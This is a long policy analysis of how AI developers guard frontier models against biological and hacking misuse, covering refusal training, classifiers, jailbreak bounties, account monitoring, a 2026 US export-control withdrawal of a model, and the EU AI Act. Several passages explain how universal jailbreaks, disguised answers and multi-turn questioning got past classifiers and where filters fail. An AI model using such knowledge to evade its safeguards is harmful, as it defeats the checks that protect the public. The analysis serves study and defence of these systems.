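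Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI classed as High in biology. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive evidence for the classification, but argued that its earlier models had been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model over it. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They found its answers to knowledge questions close to a specialist's, but also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI then gave people without a biology background two quizzes on dangerous agents, with and without access to the version with safeguards. The average score was 44.7% without it and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect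 a large effect and found none, so a modest one remains possible.

OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 and, in 2026, with the GPT-5.6 models, treating them as High while again acknowledging that the evidence was inconclusive. In each case, doubt about the capability led OpenAI to add safeguards, whereas under a rule prohibiting the capability, the same doubt would have been a reason to withhold the model. In *Risky Business*, NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's precautionary approach as essential for emerging technologies.

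### From refusal training to rapid repair

The innermost safeguard is the model's training. A developer can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which matters most for models that anyone can download. OpenAI sorts biological requests into three groups. Its models must refuse all help with weaponisation, which has hardly any legitimate use. They must not give detailed, actionable help with high-risk "dual-use" work, which could serve a vaccine developer or an attacker. They may give general scientific explanations. When biosafety specialists tried to get forbidden material from ChatGPT agent, training alone produced safe responses to about 88% of a set of their hardest prompts.

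People get past such training with jailbreaks, ways of wording or arranging requests that lead a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, so whoever has one in effect has an unprotected model. Both companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they expect a novice would need a lot of help over weeks or months. Anthropic said at the launch that it was not trying to stop jailbreaks that work only on some questions, or to stop people from extracting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

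The next layer is the classifier, a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers also check an answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. At first they covered only biological weapons. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out anything about biology and a slower reasoning model to sort it into the three groups. On a deliberately difficult test set, the slower model flagged 84% of the content it should have, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch more even though this meant blocking some safe uses.

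The safeguards block some of the people with the best reasons to ask, so Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions. Anthropic exempts organisations from certain classifier blocks after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. It keeps monitoring them and can turn the filter back on. OpenAI planned a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence, which would give detailed answers to dual-use questions but still refuse to help with weaponisation. Developers have since used similar arrangements for models that are good at hacking. But exemptions do not reach everyone in time. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention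 during a hantavirus outbreak.

Account monitoring is meant to catch what the filters miss. OpenAI scans ChatGPT agent's conversations, has specialists review suspicious ones, bans users who seek help with a biological threat and may report extreme cases to the police. In a test of this process on two days of traffic from OpenAI's own testers, the reviewers banned every tester who had been active. The *Journal* found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that experts who later read some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these exchanges, but the users had already received the answers.

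Both companies also pay outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 in 2025 and later raised the maximum to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Anthropic estimated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours for a top-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour, and it pays firms to watch black markets for signs that buyers offer more. OpenAI doubled its top reward to $50,000 in 2026 and made its programme permanent, though participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, complains that companies dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee to act at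 all. It also says that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

The last step is repair, in which Anthropic's engineers use a language model to write many variations on a reported attack, then train a new classifier on them. This takes 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two of evaluation, though deploying the new classifier can take days. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial on about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing. Engineers trained a classifier on variations of the older half, and the success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. False alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

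### What the classifier studies measured

Anthropic bases its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on a "constitution" that lists in ordinary language what users may and may not ask for. A language model writes thousands of examples of permitted and forbidden requests, then paraphrases, translates and disguises them, and engineers train the classifiers on the results. Without the list of permitted subjects, the classifiers would block too much ordinary chemistry and biology.

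Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two versions of their classifiers, and their best-known results come from different versions. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a commercial product.

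The researchers then built a practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and ran a large collection of ready-made attacks against it. With refusal training alone, 86% of the attacks succeeded, and adding the classifiers cut that to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's later summary. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. This version was not tested in the 3,000 hours of human attacks. When Anthropic later opened a classifier to public attack, 339 participants got past it on the first question, and four of them got past it on all eight, each after at least 33 hours.

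A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed a weakness of the original design. The old filter judged answers without the requests behind them, so an attacker could disguise a harmful answer to look harmless by itself. The new one judges each answer together with its request. This increased the filter's compute use by half, so the researchers added a first stage that uses little compute, checks every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

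In the final system the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the protected model computes anyway while it writes. It costs almost nothing to run. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the result exceeds a set level, the system blocks the exchange. The two parts work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

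| System | Cost, relative to the older filter | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here means one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found one such jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of work on the final system.

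The reduction in computation is impressive and easy to measure, but the gain in robustness is less certain because a single discovery gives little information about the underlying rate. By the usual statistical formula, one success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate more than five times as high, which would be worse than the older filter's. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

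Automated tools have since outperformed the bounty hunters. Anthropic has published the results of the comparison with outside testers that met its roadmap goal in October 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of biological filter, the automated system won 23 of 24 contests and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. This gives Anthropic a cheaper way to find weaknesses before others do. It also undermines the argument that jailbreaks are rare because each takes a skilled person dozens of hours, since attackers may eventually have similar tools.

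Protection also varies widely between companies. Testers for the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though none of Grok 4.5's were in biology. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got potentially dangerous biological answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Both findings can be true because a filter can stop every known method that works across a whole field and still let through some dangerous answers to a user who keeps asking.

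### The arithmetic of a filter

A classifier scores each exchange, and its operators choose the score at which they block it. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which are serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon. These figures and those in the next table are invented.

| Setting | Dangerous conversations caught | Missed | False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations blocked |
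|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 20 | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 0.4% | 40,000 |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 5% | 500,000 |

Even at the loose setting, only about one blocked conversation in 64 is dangerous. Dangerous requests are so rare that the harmless conversations blocked by mistake, though a tiny fraction of ten million, far outnumber the hundred dangerous ones. A block alone is therefore poor evidence against a user, which is a good reason to have people review accounts before banning them.

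Moving from the loose setting to the middle one stops 15 more dangerous conversations and blocks 35,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,300 for each. Moving on to the strict setting costs 115,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one stopped. Let *H* be the expected harm from a missed dangerous conversation and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless one. A stricter setting is worth having if

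(extra dangerous conversations caught) × H > (extra harmless conversations blocked) × c

The company should therefore prefer the middle setting to the loose one if *H* is more than about 2,300 times *c*, and the strict setting to the middle one if *H* is more than 115,000 times *c*. These are break-even points like Bernoulli's, except that nobody knows *H*. Most dangerous conversations would cause no harm, but one might lead to an epidemic.

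The average rates can also understate how often the filter blocks conversations about biology. If 100,000 of the ten million conversations are about biology and all the false alarms fall among them, the loose setting blocks one biology conversation in twenty, although the overall rate is only 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues saw this effect with chemistry questions, where false alarms rose more noticeably than in general traffic. According to the *Journal*, OpenAI's executives were reluctant to have their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on them. If the company exempts vetted biologists from the filter, a stricter setting for everyone else does less damage.

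Engineers often fix the false-alarm rate and then catch as many dangerous answers as they can within it. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a standard set of conversations. A company that works this way first decides how many false alarms its users will put up with, and the number of dangerous answers it tolerates depends on that choice.

### Forbidden answers within a tolerated risk

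In its safeguards report, Anthropic is unusually open about tolerating some failure. The company's policy required it to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic decided that this did not require a filter that never fails, because such a standard would demand measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If they were available far more often, it would consider more burdensome remedies. This tolerated range of failure is an example of what Foucault called a "bandwidth of the acceptable".

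This arrangement includes real prohibitions. OpenAI's models must refuse to help with weaponisation even when a vetted biodefence laboratory asks. The refusal may disappoint a customer, but OpenAI loses little by it, since by its own account hardly anyone has a legitimate use for such help. In dual-use biology, where most of the customers are, the limit depends on who is asking, and vetted organisations can receive an exemption. This vetting is discipline in Foucault's sense, because staff examine an organisation's legitimacy, security and past conduct and can withdraw its exemption if it breaks the rules.

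Anthropic sells the same model to everyone and adjusts the filter around it. A ban on the capability would have kept Opus 4 off the market until Anthropic had settled the doubt, and it would have applied to vetted biologists too. For ordinary users without an exemption, the arrangement could still be called a ban, because the model will not discuss certain subjects with them. Gaps in the filter don't rule this out, since any ban is imperfectly enforced.

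A more serious objection is that misuse on this scale has left no death records to average, and a single catastrophe could outweigh decades of benefits. A period without a catastrophe is poor evidence that the risk is low. If none occurs for *n* years, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n* a year. Eighteen months without one would therefore rule out only rates above about two a year.

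Anthropic concedes that the risk "cannot be quantified" from solid real-world statistics, and it did not try to estimate expected deaths. It looked for the most likely routes to a weapon, put obstacles in them, and measured events that happen often enough to count, such as successful jailbreaks, along with the hours needed to find them and the time needed to repair the filter. OpenAI similarly accepts that someone may find a new universal jailbreak after release. It expects that this will be difficult and that many who try will be banned, and it expects to find and repair the weakness before anyone completes a project lasting weeks or months.

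Much of the argument depends on the length of such a project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they are not with a universal jailbreak, because a method that works on one question will probably work on the next.

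Anthropic's figure of one day in five to ten would give an attacker six to twelve days with a working jailbreak over a sixty-day project. The gaps would badly hamper someone who needs constant advice, but would be much less of a problem for someone who can save up questions. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance, which it considers less likely. Outsiders cannot properly check that judgement, because the company keeps the details of its threat models secret to avoid helping attackers.

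## Hacking-capable models and the US withdrawal order of June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI sold models with biological knowledge to everyone and filtered the answers, but at first they sold the models that were best at hacking only to customers they chose. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019, when it published only a small version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

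### Defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Anthropic gave selected organisations access for defensive security work through Project Glasswing, a programme whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

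OpenAI had opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Individuals could join by verifying their identity, and companies could apply on behalf of their staff. The models refused fewer of members' requests for security work, but members still could not use them to write malware, steal data or attack systems without permission.

The argument for giving defenders access first is that they can fix flaws before attackers get the model. Once a company has patched a flaw and its users have installed the patch, an attacker with the same model can no longer exploit it, so a head start of a few months permanently removes some of the danger. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has patched yet. But a head start protects only the software that the chosen partners examine, and those partners are unlikely to include small organisations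 such as community banks and rural hospitals.

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that blocked dangerous hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who slipped past them would usually get only harmless help. It made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch and expected users to find it frustrating. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, which it said hurt it with customers.

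### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the launch, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The definition would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

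The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether an unreleased model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before even a restricted release to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners with officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some dangerous models could escape review if their developers declined to take part or 30 days was too short to find the problem.

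The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security explains that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

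### From 12 June to 1 July

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

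Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without giving details of the threat. The two sides disagree about why the talks failed. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem and that officials then reluctantly imposed the controls. Anthropic told officials that it thought the finding was minor.

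At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable users lost access by about 10 p.m.

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further concern about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

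Anthropic objected that the jailbreak had exposed no unusual capability. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

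This was an argument from marginal risk. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the researchers had got out of the model, all of which other models would also provide. Officials seem to have been thinking about the capabilities the filter still blocked. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. A hole in the filter of a model that does pass that bar is worrying even if only harmless material has come through so far, because there may be other holes. But outside and in-house testers had already spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, which is stronger evidence about the filter than one narrow success. On the public evidence, Anthropic had the stronger argument, though the government has not published its own evidence.

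Anthropic nevertheless had to satisfy officials about the filter. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes "agonising rounds of negotiation" in which the company explained and demonstrated what its classifiers could and could not do. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. When it blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. The new classifier therefore seems unlikely to have made anyone much safer.

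The US restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

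OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

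| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Glasswing partners | Unreleased |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | Partners known to the government |
| 1 July | Public, with a stricter filter | Approved US organisations | Partners known to the government |
| 8 July | Public, with a stricter filter | Approved US organisations | Cleared for broad release |

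### What Anthropic agreed to

In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet these commitments.

Anthropic said that before broadly releasing a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards and provide staff to help test both. It will also tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside computing power for joint research. Some of these measures continued arrangements that were nearly two years old.

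Mythos 5 returned to fewer users than before. It was still limited to approved US institutions in late July, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and Anthropic was negotiating with the government over access for the other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign. In June Anthropic had chosen who received the less protected version, but by July it needed the government's agreement.

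Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, because neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for when to act. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

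By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria. It might well score high on the others, since the technique Anthropic described was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic and the officials could therefore have agreed on every score and still disagreed about whether to withdraw the model, unless they had agreed beforehand how to weight the criteria.

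### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions the Commerce Department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. If there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, the department's regulations also let it privately inform a company that a licence is required. The department had fairly regularly sent these "is informed" letters to chip exporters about particular customers. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

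One weakness is that the rule concerns listed countries such as China and Russia, while the order also covered a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's own offices.

A deeper problem is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but someone who types a question and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the objection that a foreign laboratory could copy the model by distillation. Software engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export,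 and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

No court decided in June whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned. The order's weak legal basis made little difference to Anthropic that Friday evening, because a company that defies an export order risks criminal penalties, and Anthropic would have had to take that risk long before a judge ruled.

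### A ban or a means of pressure

The order formally required only a licence, but it prohibited the models in practice because Anthropic had no licence and had to stop serving customers within hours. One could read the episode as a temporary prohibition, imposed because officials thought the models too dangerous to leave in use and lifted because they changed their minds. The early events fit this reading well. Officials asked for withdrawal, and Lutnick gave no specific account of the threat in the letter. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, were still asking what criteria the department would use to restore access, whether other models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

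The order's end looks much more like bargaining. US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to people cited by Fortune (2026). Sacks had said on the first weekend that the administration hoped Fable could return as soon as possible. Fable returned with all its abilities, and the government had gained a say in future releases and the option of repeating the order. OpenAI then gave up an open launch after only a request.

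The second reading explains more. A government that considered the capability intolerable would hardly have approved the less protected version first, for companies that run critical infrastructure. That choice follows the developers' policy of giving defenders early access. But there is little sign that officials planned this from the start. They may have wanted the model withdrawn by Friday evening and only decided afterwards what to ask for.

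The order was also partly disciplinary. The new classifier was a condition of some kind for resuming, but it blocked one way to get abilities that other models already offered. The promise to involve the government in later releases will probably matter for longer. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. That sounds like a complaint about how Anthropic behaved towards its supervisor, and the order corrected that behaviour.

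### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He used the phrase in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), which discusses what the administration had left unexplained. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that no single step created a licence, but that the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who may use them early and when the public may have them. Conner sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. He accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with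 compulsory disclosure and court review.

Some people with very different politics agree about what has happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, says its author called the executive order an involuntary preapproval regime when it was signed, and considers that prediction confirmed.

The administration describes its policy as voluntary collaboration. Formally it is, because the executive order disclaims licensing and does not oblige any developer to seek permission. OpenAI agreed to a request, and a senior White House official told Politico that the controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But an official also told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Anthropic had just lost its two best models,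 so a developer that heard this would be foolish to treat the process as optional, and Conner is right about the incentives.

Even "licensing" may be too generous a word, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the requirements and can usually appeal against a refusal. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter of 30 June contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented Legion in its lawsuit, so it is not a neutral critic, but the omissions are clear.

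### Secret limits

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it. By mid-October, Conner was still asking which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to the National Law Review, the Commerce Department also did not publish its letters to Anthropic in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations.

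Officials have good reasons to keep part of such a system secret. If they published their hacking tests, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses the government worries about most. These risks justify hiding the test questions, but not who may see a model, how long a review can last or how a developer can challenge the result.

Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by asking the government. Any company that suspects its model is near the threshold has to ask, so officials will also see models that fall below it. The company also cannot design safeguards to meet a requirement it has not seen. This uncertainty may make developers more careful, but it deters harmless releases as well as dangerous ones.

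All three of Foucault's mechanisms work less well when the limit is secret. People cannot obey a prohibition if they do not know what it forbids, and inspectors cannot fairly correct a company towards a norm they have not shown it. A security mechanism can run for a while on a limit known only to officials, but outsiders cannot check whether that limit is set correctly, because they cannot count how often the government held back a harmless model or cleared a dangerous one. Bernoulli wanted the orphans' hospital to publish its registers for much the same reason.

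Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that secretly approves one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's. He has no evidence of this, but nobody could rule it out from public records. Leicht expects classification to reinforce itself, because intelligence agencies will argue that only they have the information needed to make decisions about AI, and civilian agencies and Congress will find those decisions harder to review.

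On the night of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute. Eighteen days later, Anthropic accepted a private agreement instead. Spencer Fane reports that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed, so its customers cannot tell what would breach them.

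## The EU AI Act, which bans some uses and manages powerful models

The European Union had published its limits for frontier models as legislation, while the US government kept its own secret in 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a short list of practices, requires AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment to go through a product-safety procedure, and makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce the risks. It also has transparency rules, such as a requirement that chatbots identify themselves as AI.

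The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, adding bans on AI-made sexual images and postponing the product-safety rules.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Named uses, such as social scoring | Nobody may sell or use AI for them | February 2025; December 2026 for "nudification" |
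| High-risk systems | AI in regulated products and in listed areas such as hiring and policing | The provider must show conformity before sale | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most powerful models | The provider must assess, reduce and report risks | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

### Bans on practices

Article 5 originally contained eight bans:

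- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, disabled people or the poor;
- social scoring;
- predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping;
- inferring emotions at work or in education;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinion;
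- live facial recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions.

Each of these is a use of AI, and the same software can be legal in other settings. A company may develop a program that detects anger in a voice. An employer may not use it to monitor staff, except for medical or safety reasons, but a call centre could use it on customers under the high-risk rules. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says authorities must assess each case on its facts. A general-purpose developer can therefore leave much of the compliance to its customers. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* describes Article 5 as a ban on "certain uses" and tells customers to avoid them.

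Most of these are real prohibitions. An employer that uses software to read workers' emotions cannot escape the ban by showing that the software is accurate or saves money, and it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on live facial recognition is looser, because police may use it to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack if the use is necessary and proportionate. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them, and that responsibility was spread across many national bodies.

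### Nudification apps

The ban that comes closest to forbidding a capability took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and a parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The European Commission, the EU's executive, included neither in its November 2025 proposal. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states' governments added both in March 2026, and the European Parliament wrote its own version of the first. By then, users had made huge numbers of such images with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

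Politicians described the measure as a ban on the technology. The lawmaker Michael McNamara called it "an outright ban" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that another lawmaker, Sergey Lagodinsky, said he had wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it" instead of reprimanding platforms.

The legal text is narrower. A provider breaks the law only by putting on the market a system whose purpose is to make such material, or one without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards whose design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and repeatable result without significant technical modification. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

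The ban simply prohibits an app that exists to undress people in photographs without their consent, but it works differently for a general image generator. The explanatory text in the Omnibus says the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. The safeguards it lists are much the same as the layers that Anthropic and OpenAI put around biological knowledge. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider can therefore comply with a ban in Article 5 even if its system occasionally produces the material the ban targets.

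The rule resembles a capability ban in one respect, because a provider can break it on the day of release, before anyone has made an illegal image. But a provider may still train and sell a model that can make such images if the safeguards are good enough. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the rule at least to make large companies think harder about protective measures, which would affect safeguards rather than what models can do.

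Those companies do not yet know exactly what "adequate" will mean. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading through their services.

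### High-risk systems

The high-risk rules come from European product law and are the clearest case of discipline in the Act. Tasos Stampelos of the browser maker Mozilla called the Act "predominantly a product safety legislation", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*.

The rules cover AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, and AI used in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. Before selling such a system, a provider must:

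1. set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product;
2. assess the risks, check the training data, and make sure that people can oversee the system;
3. write technical documentation that lets an authority verify all this;
4. pass a conformity assessment, which compares the system with the legal requirements;
5. sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark familiar from toys and kettles.

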